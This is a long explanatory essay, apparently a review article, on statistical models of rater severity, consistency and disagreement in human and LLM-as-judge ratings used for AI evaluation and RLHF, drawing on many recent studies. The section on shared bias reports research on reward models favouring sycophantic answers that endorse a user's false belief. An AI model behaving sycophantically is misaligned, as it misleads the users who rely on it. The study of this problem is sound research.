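Fit values well above 1 indicate erratic scoring, while those well below 1 indicate scores that are too predictable, as when a rater gives almost everything a 3. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.5 to 1.5 as the conventional range. But Eckes and Jin caution that several rater habits can affect these statistics, so an unusual value isn't enough to identify the cause.

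Poor fit doesn't necessarily mean that a rater was careless. If most raters value detail and one consistently values brevity, the model's estimates of quality will mostly reflect detail, and that one rater will fit badly. Raters who share a bias fit well, so good fit doesn't rule out bias. Niu, Bradley and colleagues recommend checking fit and overlap before interpreting severities in *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*.

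A rater's severity may also change with what they are judging. Eckes, in *Rater effects*, calls this differential rater functioning and says it may depend on, for example, the subgroup of examinees, the scoring criterion or the type of task. To model it, analysts subtract a further term β_jm, the extra severity of rater j towards group m. Suppose a rater is harsher than average by 1 on political answers and more lenient by 1 on all others. If half the answers are political, the rater's overall severity is about 0, and a correction based on it would do almost nothing. Unlike constant severity, this bias also remains when the rater compares a political answer with a non-political one.

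Severity can also drift over time. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, let a rater's bias towards each subject depend on the quality of the previous subject, and let the slope change over the session as the rater learns or tires. To use such a model, a developer would need to record the order of the judgements.

### Correcting the scores of summaries

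*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2025) applied the many-facet Rasch model to part of the data that OpenAI released with its 2020 work on summarisation. In this part, 15 trained raters scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 on coherence, factual accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The 6,312 ratings covered 19 sources of summaries, including language models trained in different ways, summaries written by people, and the first three sentences of each article.

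Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish measured agreement on the 371 summaries that at least two raters had scored. They used weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones and is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It ranged from .31 for coherence to .50 for accuracy. They attribute the low values to the many scores of 7, because when almost all scores are the same, kappa can be low even if raters usually agree. On accuracy, 68.5% of the paired scores were identical.

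The model found three raters who were consistently lenient and three who were mostly severe. One of the severe raters, Rater 10, also showed strong centrality. (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish write at one point that raters who avoid the extremes have closely spaced thresholds, but the index they use treats wide spacing as centrality, in line with Eckes and Jin.)

The correction changed the ranking of the sources. By raw averages, T5 was the best language model, a model trained to imitate summaries of news articles was second, and a model trained on human feedback was third. After the correction, two models trained on human feedback came first and second, ahead of T5 and the summaries written by people. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that some sources had looked good only because lenient raters scored them.

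#### Whether the corrected scores share a scale

This conclusion requires the corrected scores of different sources to be comparable, and there is reason to doubt that they are. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a separate model to each of the 19 sources, so each fit has its own undetermined constant. Suppose that, if raters have an average severity of 0, the ratings imply an average quality of 2 for source A and 1.5 for source B. B's ratings are equally compatible with an average quality of 2.5 and an average severity of 1. If the two fits set their zero points differently, B can overtake A without any change in the data.

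The published results include a pattern that such a shift would produce. For one of the two human-feedback models that rose to the top, the raters were estimated to be severe, and Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish say this severity made its raw scores too low. But raising the zero point of that fit would increase both the estimated severity of its raters and the estimated quality of its summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish do not report how they set the zero point for each fit.

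A difference of one point in log-odds may also represent a different amount of quality in each fit. A Rasch model fixes every slope at 1, so it estimates larger differences in quality when ratings are more consistent.

*Rating the Raters* connects two separate scales, one from a model fitted to human ratings and the other from a model fitted to ratings by language models. To compare question difficulty across the scales, the researchers shifted one by a constant so that the question about a comment's sentiment had the same difficulty on both. For the summaries, an analyst could choose the shifts so that each rater's severity stayed about the same from source to source. This assumes that raters are not truly harsher on some sources, an assumption that differential rater functioning would violate.

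A joint model would be better. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried one with a term for each source, but the data could not determine its parameters. A likely reason is that each summary has only one source, so raising a source's term and lowering the quality of all its summaries by the same amount leaves the predictions unchanged. The source term is unnecessary, because a model with one severity per rater across all 19 sources could estimate the quality of each summary, and the analyst could then average those estimates by source.

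Severity may also explain less of the new ranking than it seems to. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so the sources largely shared the same harsh and lenient raters. When Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a model with no rater terms, one of the human-feedback models had already moved from third place among the language models to second. Replacing points with log-odds can change a ranking by itself, because it stretches the top of the scale, where many of these scores lie. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their results a "proof-of-concept", and the ranking is better read as a demonstration of the method than as evidence that the human-feedback models wrote the best summaries.

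Cong and colleagues avoided the problem by analysing all 1,600 of their summaries, from 16 systems, in one model that gave each rater a single severity. They did fit separate models to the two groups of raters, eight humans and 17 language models, to test whether the same summaries were hard to judge for both groups. They measured difficulty as the average gap between actual and predicted scores. The correlation between the groups was only 0.145, and it was 0.170 when they repeated the analysis with one combined model, so the separate scales did not explain the low correlation.

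Even on a common scale, a change in ranking may be due to chance. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested for this with 12 language models that graded 2,377 student essays. On the Portuguese essays, scored from 0 to 1,000, the strictest and most lenient models were 219 points apart, although all 12 correlated similarly with human scores, between .47 and .56. Sunkavalli then ranked the models by their agreement with human scores, before and after adjusting for severity. The largest reversal was .029, well below the .107 needed to rule out chance. So severity can change scores a lot without detectably changing which model ranks first.

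Sunkavalli also compared five pairs of model versions and found that severity changed in every pair, by up to 133 points. A developer who estimated a model's severity once and kept subtracting that estimate after the model was updated would be like a poll aggregator who kept using an old estimate of a polling firm's bias after the firm changed its procedures.

### A scale for hate speech

Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, recruited 11,143 raters in the United States to judge 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. Each rater answered ten questions about each comment, from whether its sentiment was negative to whether it called for genocide. Their model combined the answers into one score per comment, on a scale from supportive to genocidal speech.

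Higher categories mean more hateful, so a "severe" rater here is reluctant to call a comment hateful, which is nearly the opposite of the everyday meaning. If a developer used such ratings to filter a model's output, the most severe raters would let the most output through.

#### Consistency without agreement

Kennedy and colleagues argue that each rater must interpret the questions consistently, so that a single severity describes that rater's judgements well, but that raters do not need to agree with each other. The harsh and lenient raters in the first table both follow the model exactly, yet they would give the answer the same score only 26% of the time. A developer who discarded raters for low agreement might lose one of them, even though the model could use the scores of both.

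In *Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments*, Eckes found that examiners for a German language test differed strongly in severity but were fairly consistent in their overall ratings.

The model gives each comment one score for all raters, so raters must be self-consistent and also put the comments in the same order, apart from random error. Two raters may each be perfectly consistent and still disagree about which of two comments is more hateful, and a difference in severity can't explain that. Kennedy and colleagues used fit statistics and other checks to remove raters who seemed to give poor-quality answers. Such checks may also remove careful raters who order the comments differently.

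Kennedy and colleagues call α_j the rater's "perspective", while Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish treat the same quantity as a rater error to remove.

#### Language models on the human scale

*Rating the Raters* used this scale to compare nine language models with people. It fixed the comment scores and question difficulties at the values estimated from human ratings, then estimated each model's severity and a new set of thresholds. This anchoring made the models' severities comparable with people's.

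All nine models were less severe than the median human rater, meaning they were more likely to rate a comment as hateful. GPT-5.4 had a severity of −0.18 and Llama 3.3 70B had −1.27, so Llama's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring categories were about three times as high. Across a larger set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be more severe, with a correlation of 0.52.

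Estimating a single severity for each model hid differences between the questions. All nine models were especially likely to answer yes when asked whether a comment was hate speech, but they were generally less likely than expected to say that it dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. When one comment told an immigrant, with profanity, to learn the language, 65.2% of the human raters called it dehumanising, compared with 22.2% of the models. The researchers suggest that the models interpret the more extreme questions more literally.

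Severity also depended on the order of the questions and the group a comment was about. Most models became more severe when the question about genocide came first, though the change was statistically significant for only four of the nine. All nine had lower thresholds for comments about Muslims than their overall severity predicted, and most had higher thresholds for comments about gay people.

The effect of question order is clearly a flaw, since the comments were the same. The differences between groups are harder to interpret, because the researchers measured them against scores from human raters. Such an anchor can show how a model differs from people, but not which of them is right. If those raters were collectively too slow to recognise hatred of Muslims, a model that recognised it correctly would appear to have an unusually low threshold.

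### Models with more than one scale

If raters order the comments differently, a model can give them different scales. *Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* (Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues, 2026) did this with 3,000 Italian social media comments on immigration. Ten raters labelled every comment as racist or not. They all agreed that 23.8% of the comments were not racist and that 5.2% were, but disagreed about the rest. One rater labelled 379 comments as racist and another labelled 1,575.

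The model sorts raters into groups and gives each comment a separate score for each group. For rater j, who belongs to group g,

P(rater j labels comment i racist) = Φ(λ_j θ_ig − γ_j),

where θ_ig is how racist the comment is on that group's scale, λ_j is the rater's slope and γ_j is the rater's threshold. The function Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability along an S-shaped curve. Cucco and colleagues did not choose the number of groups in advance. The model estimated it from the data and found two, one with six raters and one with four.

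The equation separates strictness from differences in viewpoint. Two raters in the larger group, A1 and A7, both have a slope of 1.47, but A1's threshold is 2.03 and A7's is 0.03. For a comment with an average score of 0, the probability of answering "racist" is 0.02 for A1 and 0.49 for A7. They often disagree, but the model treats them as applying the same idea of racism with different cut-offs. Raters in different groups can also disagree about which comments are worse.

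The two groups' scores correlated at 0.60, so they ranked most comments in roughly the same order. The comments they disagreed on contained more political language, and Cucco and colleagues suggest that the boundary between opinion and racist rhetoric is in dispute there. On a single scale, these differences would appear as poor fit or low slopes, and would probably count most against the smaller group.

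Ten raters are too few to show how common such groups are. The ten also had similar backgrounds, and the model requires each of them to belong to exactly one group. Cucco and colleagues report that the model fits better when the two scales are allowed to correlate, but they do not report a direct comparison with a single scale. That comparison would be useful because the correlation between the two scales is 0.60.

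The method also needs far more data per rater than most preference datasets contain. Each rater here judged 3,000 comments, while raters in PRISM had a median of six conversations. And the groups' scales have no common zero, because the model sets the average comment to 0 for each group. If one group sees more racism overall, the difference appears in its raters' thresholds, and a developer cannot tell from the data which group's scale to use.

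## What evidence can tell bias from disagreement

The rater models described so far measure how much a rater differs from the others, but a developer who wants to correct the difference needs to know what caused it. Different kinds of evidence can rule out some of the causes. The developer has to plan the feedback collection to produce most of this evidence, because later analysis can't supply it.

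### A bias that every rater shares

Suppose every rater has the same slight bias toward answers that agree with the user. Because no rater differs from the rest, every estimated house effect is close to zero, and the shared bias makes the raters agree with each other more. The reward model then gives too much reward to answers that agree with the user, just as a poll model without an anchor includes the firms' average bias in its estimate of support.

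Cademartori (2023), in *Identifiability and Falsifiability*, gives a formula for how little such data can reveal. Let a measurement be the sum of θ, which we want to know, λ, which we don't, and random error with a variance of 1. Before taking the measurement, we expect θ and λ to scatter around zero with variances σ_θ² and σ_λ². The measurement's information about θ is then

½ ln(1 + σ_θ² / (1 + σ_λ²)),

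which shrinks to zero as σ_λ² grows.

For ratings, θ is an answer's quality and λ is the bias that all raters share. Suppose a developer's first guess at the quality has a standard deviation of 30 points, and the average rating has a random error of 10 points. The table shows the uncertainty that remains after the developer sees the ratings, under three assumptions about how large the shared bias might be. All figures are standard deviations in points.

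| Shared bias | Remaining uncertainty | With unlimited ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 12.8 | 9.5 |
| 30 | 21.8 | 21.2 |

If the shared bias could be as large as the differences in quality, paying for unlimited ratings barely helps.

A bias that adds the same amount to every answer cancels in comparisons, but a bonus for agreeing with the user doesn't, because only some answers receive it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this case, defining sycophancy as endorsing a false belief that the user has expressed. For a prompt that contains such a belief, the paper measures bias as the log-odds that raters choose an answer that agrees with the user over one that corrects the user, averaged over every such pair. It proves that if the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters correctly, agreeing answers get a higher average reward than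 correcting ones exactly when this measure is positive.

The measure can favour the kind of answer that wins fewer comparisons. If agreeing answers win 60% of the time on nine pairings in ten, but only 1% of the time on the tenth, they win 54% of all comparisons. But their average log-odds is −0.09, so the reward slightly favours correction.

This bias favors answers that match the user's opinion, whatever it is. The same raters could reward left-wing answers to left-wing users and right-wing answers to right-wing users, so recruiting a politically balanced pool of raters would not remove the bias.

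Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement with the user. They took factual questions and added a sign that the user believed a wrong answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and publicly available reward models scored them all. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then had a language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more candidates made the final answer more likely to repeat the user's mistake on prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher, and more likely to correct it on the rest.

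These results describe reward models, and raters are only one possible cause. A reward model may score a wrong answer higher because it can't identify the right one, and answers written to different instructions may differ in tone or length as well as in agreement. For evidence about the raters themselves, Shapira and colleagues cite an earlier analysis by Sharma and colleagues. It found that people tended to prefer answers matching the user's beliefs, even after adjusting for truthfulness. Both findings depend on knowing which answers were true, because otherwise higher scores for agreement might only mean that users are usually right.

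Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is stronger when people rate answers to their own prompts, since a rater who holds a mistaken belief will tend to reward answers that agree with it. PRISM's participants rated answers to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues did not test the conjecture, but a developer could do so by having other people rate the same answers to the same prompts.

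Working conditions are another possible source of shared bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that strain at work may push many raters in the same direction, and notes that averaging would not remove this bias and no quality check based on agreement would detect it. The paper offers this as a hypothesis and does not measure the effect. Existing datasets are of little use for testing it because they rarely record raters' breaks, workload or earlier tasks.

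### Substitutes for an election result

An election can serve as an anchor whether or not the voters chose wisely, because officials count everyone's vote. Votes express values, so an anchor for matters of value is possible in principle. But nobody measures what a whole population thinks of two chatbot answers, so developers have to use partial substitutes.

Questions with known answers are the most direct evidence, and they made the sycophancy measurements possible. But they cover only part of what raters do. A developer who measures a bias on trivia questions and uses it to correct judgements of personal advice assumes that the bias is the same in both, much as an aggregator who reuses a house effect from the previous election assumes that it hasn't changed.

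Questions of value have known answers mainly at the extremes. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to score the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. They set a question about the weather in Seattle at 0 and a question about trafficking children at 100. Few people would dispute either score, so a rater who reversed them would clearly have misunderstood the task. But two raters can accept both examples and still score everything in between differently. In this study, raters disagreed most about prompts of medium to high harm.

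Experts can adjudicate questions of fact and of the developer's intention. For the latter, the people who wrote the policy can settle what it requires, and raters can be checked against their rulings. Liu, Wang and colleagues estimated that checking an individual rater this way often takes hundreds of expert judgements. Checking for a shared bias takes far fewer in total, because the developer has only one number to estimate and can pool all the raters. Suppose experts identify 200 pairs in which a long and a short answer are equally good. If raters choose the long answer in 60% of them, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

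An expert may be just one more rater on matters of value. The mental health specialists disagreed because they held different clinical philosophies, so appointing one of them as judge could not have settled the question.

Later outcomes, such as whether a program passes its tests or a forecast comes true, are the closest equivalent to an election result. Advice has outcomes too, but someone must decide which ones count. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical health assistant that learns to say what comforts patients at the time instead of what helps them in the long run. Patients' health a year later could expose that bias, provided the developer had already decided that health matters more than comfort.

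A developer can test for bias without knowing which answer is best by changing one feature, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether raters' choices change. The simplest change is to swap the order of two answers. A developer can also pad an answer with sentences that repeat earlier points. If raters prefer the padded version, extra information can't be the reason. This test can separate a shared taste for length from the value of longer answers, which ordinary comparisons cannot do, but it relies on the developer's judgement that the padding is worthless.

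Researchers can alter answers to questions of value just as easily. If they add a moral warning to half the answers, they will learn how much raters dislike warnings, but not whether the dislike is a bias, because that depends on whether the answer needed a warning.

When the target is a population's opinion, the nearest equivalent to an election is a careful survey of that population on a small set of contested pairs. It would have the usual survey errors, but a developer could use it to measure how far the ordinary raters' opinions differ from the population's. For matters of value, this survey and the altered answers are the most useful substitutes for an election. Experts and later outcomes help only once someone has decided whose judgement counts or which outcomes matter.

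### Overlap between raters

An anchor fixes the average level of all raters. Placing raters relative to one another requires items that more than one of them has rated, and datasets vary widely in how many such items they have.

DICES is a dataset of 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people labelled for safety. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) describes it as one of the rare fully crossed datasets, meaning that every rater judged every item. If one DICES rater flags 30 conversations as unsafe and another flags 90, the gap can't be due to differences in the conversations they saw.

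In PRISM, at the other extreme, Kirk and colleagues had participants score only the replies in their own conversations. Two raters share an item only if they happen to type the same prompt and receive the same reply. If a rater shares no items with anyone else, adding 10 points to that rater's offset and subtracting 10 points from the quality of every reply they scored leaves the predicted scores unchanged. PRISM therefore leaves nearly one constant undetermined for each of its 1,500 raters, whereas a poll model without an anchor leaves only one in total, because all the firms measure the same public opinion.

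The raters did at least score the same 21 language models, so an analyst could use the models to link the raters, assuming that each model answers everyone's prompts equally well. Two features of PRISM make this assumption doubtful. People's choice of topic was partly related to their background, although every topic attracted a mix of people. And after the opening turn, the software continued each conversation with the model the rater had scored highest, so later scores are for a model the rater already liked. Using only the opening turns avoids the second problem but not the first. Raj's method instead links the raters through a reward model, so it is limited by how well the reward model scores responses on each rater's topics.

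Full crossing is more than a developer needs to estimate offsets. If a single score has a random error of 20 points, and two raters have both scored the same m answers, the gap between their offsets has a standard error of

20 × √(2/m).

The standard error of the gap between two raters is 10 points for 8 shared answers, 4 points for 50, and 2.3 points for the 150 prompts in PluriHarms, which is also fully crossed. Raters can also be linked through a third person, but the errors accumulate. If Ann and Ben share 50 answers, Ben and Cara share a different 50, and Ann and Cara share none, the standard error of the gap between Ann and Cara is 5.7 points. Mixing the same 50 answers into every rater's work would therefore be enough for most purposes.

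#### Counting raters as well as ratings

When one person judges many items, that person's habits affect all of them, so 100 ratings from one rater contain less information than single ratings from 100 raters. Suppose rater offsets have a standard deviation of 10 points and single ratings have a random error of 20. Five raters each score the same 100 answers, which gives 500 ratings. The variance of the overall average has one part from the raters and one from random error:

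10²/5 + 20²/500 = 20.8,

so the standard error is 4.6 points. An analyst who treats the 500 ratings as independent will get a standard error of 1.0. If 50 raters had scored ten answers each, the true figure would have been 1.7.

Pandita and colleagues measured the effect on real ratings by repeatedly simulating a comparison of two AI systems, one that matched the human ratings and one with a fraction of its responses altered at random. In one version, they resampled the DICES raters, keeping each person's ratings together. In the other, they resampled ratings separately for each conversation, as if a new set of people had judged each one.

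With 30% of responses altered and 5,000 ratings, the comparison of the two systems' accuracy had a p-value of 0.045 when the analysis tracked rater identity and 0.019 when it did not. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the systems were equally good.) With 20% altered, the analysis that ignored rater identity found a significant difference at 25,000 ratings, while the one that tracked it found none at 50,000, the largest number tested.

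Most datasets fall between DICES and PRISM. Pandita and colleagues studied a set of social media comments that raters had labelled for toxicity in batches of 20. They found that accounting for the batches raised the number of ratings needed from 500 to 2,500 on four of their eight measures, including accuracy.

The simulations drew raters separately for the two systems. If the same people judge both, their offsets cancel and the loss of precision should be smaller. A developer can check this only if the dataset records who gave each rating, and many public datasets do not.

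### Asking the same question twice

Even in a fully crossed dataset, a rater may score one answer unexpectedly low for two quite different reasons. The rater may have a lasting objection to that answer, or may have been distracted for a moment. A model that includes both is

score = quality + rater's offset + rater's lasting taste for this answer + momentary error.

With one score per rater and answer, the last two terms, lasting taste and momentary error, can't be separated. If the rater scores the same answer again later, the two scores differ only because of momentary error, and their difference has twice that error's variance. Suppose scores vary around the quality and offset terms with a variance of 400, and the difference between repeated scores has a variance of 500. Momentary error then has a variance of 250, half of 500, which leaves 150 of the 400 for lasting taste.

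#### Accidental repeats in PRISM

PRISM has no planned repeats, but some raters entered much the same prompt more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues found 136 pairs in which one rater gave scores at least 15 points apart after entering nearly identical prompts. The rater had received the same answer both times in only 65 of these pairs, so the change in score may have been reasonable in about half of them. Requiring the same language model as well left the 44 cases mentioned earlier, which the researchers sorted by hand.

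| Interpretation | Cases | Average gap | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real attitude | 25 | 36.5 | A correct answer about geocaching, scored 89 and 15 |
| Preference formed on the spot | 14 | 33.1 | A non-committal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Failure of measurement | 4 | 31.0 | A reply that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled attitude | 1 | 22.0 | Agreement with a remark about people who lead insurrections, scored 63 and 85 |

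The greeting that one rater scored 10, 50 and 100 belongs in the first row. But PRISM raters saw up to four replies at once on the opening turn, so the rater may have scored the greeting relative to the replies beside it. In that case, the different scores would not be a sign of carelessness.

The researchers assigned the categories from their own reading of the content, not from anything the raters said about their reasons. One criterion was whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the exchange, so all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like went in the first row. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a missing attitude and a very unstable one could produce identical scores. The proportions in the table are therefore weak evidence about how often each cause occurs.

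#### The same request in different words

No rater judged the same prompt twice in PluriHarms, but it included three pairs of prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues considered to be the same request in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a rater's two scores were more than 30 points apart. For the pair that asked how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, one rater gave scores of 100 and 0.

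Across all raters, one wording in that pair averaged 79.6 and the other 64.7. The choice of words shifted the average for the whole pool by about 15 points, and comparing raters with each other would not have detected a shift they shared. A shift this large may not be typical, since the averages for the other two pairs differed by about a point or less. Also, one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and some raters may have seen a difference between them.

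#### The 13-point gap

The 13.2-point difference in harm scores mentioned earlier is between the more consistent and less consistent halves of the PluriHarms raters. Discarding the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only half as much, about 6.6 points.

Ghafouri and colleagues had no repeat ratings, so they measured consistency indirectly. They grouped prompts by theme, such as privacy or harm to children, and measured the variance of each rater's scores within each theme. They then divided this by the variance expected from random groups of the same rater's scores. A low ratio means the rater scored prompts on the same theme similarly.

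The scale's upper limit could still produce part of the gap. Dividing by the rater's own baseline helps when someone scores nearly everything at 100, because that rater's baseline is small too, but part of the problem can remain. Suppose ten prompts deserve scores of 10, 20 and so on up to 100, and the five most harmful belong to one theme. A rater who gives exactly those scores has a ratio of 0.27 on that theme. A harsher rater who is equally careful adds 30 points to each score but has to stop at 100, so the theme's scores become 90, 100, 100, 100 and 100, and the ratio falls to 0.04.

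On a theme made up of the five mildest prompts, the harsher rater's ratio would be 0.48 and the first rater's would again be 0.27, so the net effect depends on how many themes lie near the top of the scale. Repeating the comparison using only themes that most raters score near the middle would show how much of the 13 points remains.

The ratio also penalises raters who make careful distinctions. Li and colleagues wrote prompts on the same subject at different levels of harm, from clearly innocent to clearly dangerous. A rater who gives every prompt about children a 90 will look more consistent than one who scores a question about school records differently from a request for help with grooming. Some of the raters in the "inconsistent" half may have read the prompts more closely.

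#### How many majorities change

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, but their more detailed account gives smaller numbers. They repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and counted a score above 50 as a vote for "harmful". Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the consistent half changed the majority on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it on 11.

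There are 150 prompts, so the first figure is 11.3%. The two figures add up to 28, or 18.7%, which is probably where the 18.6% comes from. If so, removing the inconsistent raters changes about one majority in nine, and the other changes come from keeping only the inconsistent raters.

Even one in nine is probably higher than a developer would see on ordinary data, because Li and colleagues designed the collection so that 64% of the prompts came from the middle three of eleven harm levels. At those levels, a shift of a few points can easily move a score across the threshold of 50 and change the verdict. A changed verdict is also not necessarily a better one. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model, and there is a further question of whether filtering would be legitimate.

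#### Planning for repeats

A developer can avoid most of these difficulties by building repeats into the task. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that raters don't remember their first answer. In their example, this adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. They also say that a reliable estimate for one rater takes 15 to 20 repeats, so each rater would have to score roughly 190 to 400 items. Even the most active of Raj's PRISM raters gave only 144 scores. For short-term raters, repeats can therefore measure how unstable the pool's scores are, but not how unstable each person's are.

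In the same study, demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency between raters, so screening raters by background is not an alternative.

### When bias and opinion fit equally well

Even if repeated ratings show that a rater's dislike of long answers is stable, it could still be a careless habit or a considered view. Dora finds long blocks of text tiresome and marks them down on sight. Emil reads every word and believes that a long answer wastes the user's time. In the model for pairwise choices, both have a slope of 1 on quality and −1 on length. They therefore have the same probability of choosing each answer in any pair, and the same probability of making any series of choices.

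Now suppose a developer has a record of choices and wants to know whether it came from someone like Dora or someone like Emil. By Bayes' rule,

odds of a careless habit after seeing the choices = odds before × P(choices | careless) / P(choices | considered).

The two probabilities on the right are equal, so the fraction is 1 and the odds do not change. A developer who first thought carelessness was twice as likely should still think so after 10,000 choices. Repeated questions don't help either, because Dora and Emil repeat their choices equally often.

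A real rater's choices may reflect both habit and opinion. If habit contributes −0.7 to the slope on length and opinion contributes −0.3, the choices depend only on the total of −1. Cademartori's formula describes this case, with opinion as θ and habit as λ. The less a developer knows in advance about the habit, the less they can learn about the opinion from the choices.

Ratings and completion times can help distinguish carelessness from disagreement. Someone who skims will probably miss errors, and so have a lower slope on quality, and will probably finish faster. In that case the likelihoods under the two explanations differ. Neither clue is conclusive, because a rater who cares about brevity above everything else will also have a low slope on quality, and an experienced rater may work quickly without being careless. The equal-likelihood argument applies to the uncertainty that remains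 after a developer has used such clues, and reducing that uncertainty takes a different kind of information.

#### Background and stated reasons

A rater's background can help predict their ratings, but it doesn't show whether a difference between raters comes from bias or opinion. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online abuse tended to rate prompts as more harmful, while more educated people tended to rate them as less harmful. They conclude that disagreement has a social structure and is not just noise. That rules out purely random error, but people who have often met with abuse may recognise dangers that others overlook, or they may see danger where there is little. The effects were also small. Traits alone explained 2.3% of the variance in ratings, and 6.9% once the model allowed them to interact, partly because most of the variation lay between prompts.

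Asking for reasons is more direct. Before the conversations, Kirk and colleagues asked participants to score how important they thought qualities such as factual accuracy were. After each conversation, participants scored how well their preferred model had done on the same qualities and how much each quality had influenced their choice. They also wrote an average of 29 words of feedback.

The results suggest some caution about stated reasons. Participants' accounts of what had influenced them correlated strongly with how well they thought the model had performed, but only weakly with what they had called important beforehand. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the particular conversations, the models or the design of the task may have weakened the second correlation. Or people may have picked an answer they liked and then gave its good points as their reasons. Stated reasons are more convincing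 when they predict something else. For example, Chen, Zheng and Zhu found that raters who asked for shorter answers in their comments also gave length less weight, at least as a group.

#### Reflection and planted errors

A developer could also show raters their own record. If Dora and Emil were each told that they had chosen the shorter answer in 45 of 50 pairs, Dora might say that she hadn't noticed and change some of her choices, while Emil would probably defend his. A preference that raters keep after seeing their record is more likely to be an opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues think that some unsettled attitudes may become firmer with deliberation, but they did not test the idea. But raters may also change their answers to please the person asking, or defend a careless choice out of pride.

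The developer can tell the two raters apart by altering answers, without asking the raters anything. The developer starts with pairs in which the longer answer is better by just enough to offset its length, so Dora and Emil each choose it half the time. The developer then adds a serious error to the last paragraph of the longer answer. Emil reads to the end and now chooses that answer only 20% of the time. Dora stops reading before she reaches the error, so she still chooses it 50% of the time.

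Suppose a rater sees five of these altered pairs and chooses the flawed answer in three. The probability of those choices is 0.5⁵ = 0.031 for someone like Dora and 0.2³ × 0.8² = 0.005 for someone like Emil, so the odds that the rater is careless rise by a factor of about six. These five pairs give evidence that 10,000 ordinary ones could not, because the two explanations predict different choices on them.

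This test detects failure to read, which is only one way for a preference to be mistaken. Emil may read every word and pass the test for planted errors, but still have misunderstood the task, for example by assuming that the answers were for a phone screen. For problems like this, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing 10 to 20 raters about how they understood the criteria. If Emil made that assumption, clearer instructions may change his choices. If he understood the task and still prefers short answers, his preference is an opinion, and the developer must decide how much it should count.

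## The models compared on one small dataset

To compare the models on the same data, this section uses an invented example in which ten raters each judge the same 20 pairs of answers, shown in random order. In the ten plain pairs, the answers are equally long but one is clearly better, and every rater picks the better one 90% of the time. In the ten contested pairs, the answers are equally good but one is short and the other long. Seven raters pick the short answer 90% of the time, and the other three pick the long one 90% of the time.

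The calculations use expected counts, so a rater who picks an answer 90% of the time picks it in exactly nine pairs out of ten.

| Raters | Plain pairs: picks the better answer | Contested pairs: picks the short answer |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the seven | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Each of the three | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| All ten together | 90% | 66% |

The three are exactly as careful as the seven and differ from them only in taste.

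### Models with one answer for everyone

The ordinary Bradley-Terry model puts the better answer ahead by ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.2, on the plain pairs, and the short answer ahead by ln(0.66/0.34), or about 0.7, on the contested ones. Correcting for offsets changes neither number, because a rater's offset cancels when the rater compares two answers.

The Dawid-Skene model takes the majority's choice as the truth. The seven match it on 18 of 20 pairs, so their estimated accuracy is 0.9. The three match it on nine plain pairs and one contested pair, so theirs is 0.5. Each vote from the three therefore has a weight of zero, and each vote from the seven has a weight of 2.2. If six of the seven choose the short answer on a contested pair and one chooses the long answer, the odds that the short answer is correct are 59,049 to 1 (9⁵ to 1), whatever the three chose.

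The model also gives these three raters zero weight on the plain pairs. This does little harm here, because seven other raters judged each pair. But if a plain pair in a larger dataset had gone only to these three, and all of them had picked the better answer, the model would leave the pair at 50–50. Their real accuracy on such pairs would justify odds of 729 to 1.

The algorithm also has a second stable solution. If it starts by treating the long answers as correct on the contested pairs, it estimates an accuracy of 0.9 for the three raters and 0.5 for the seven, and it keeps treating the long answers as correct. This solution has a lower likelihood because it explains three raters' choices well and seven raters' badly. The model therefore favors the short answers because more raters prefer them, and it turns a 66% preference into near-certainty that they are correct.

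Some training methods go further and partly reverse doubtful votes. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates a confidence w for each label, then trains the language model on the label with weight w and on the opposite label with weight 1 − w. In this example, the three raters' votes for long answers would probably get a low w, so the language model would learn mostly from the opposite labels.

#### Difficulty, fit and slope

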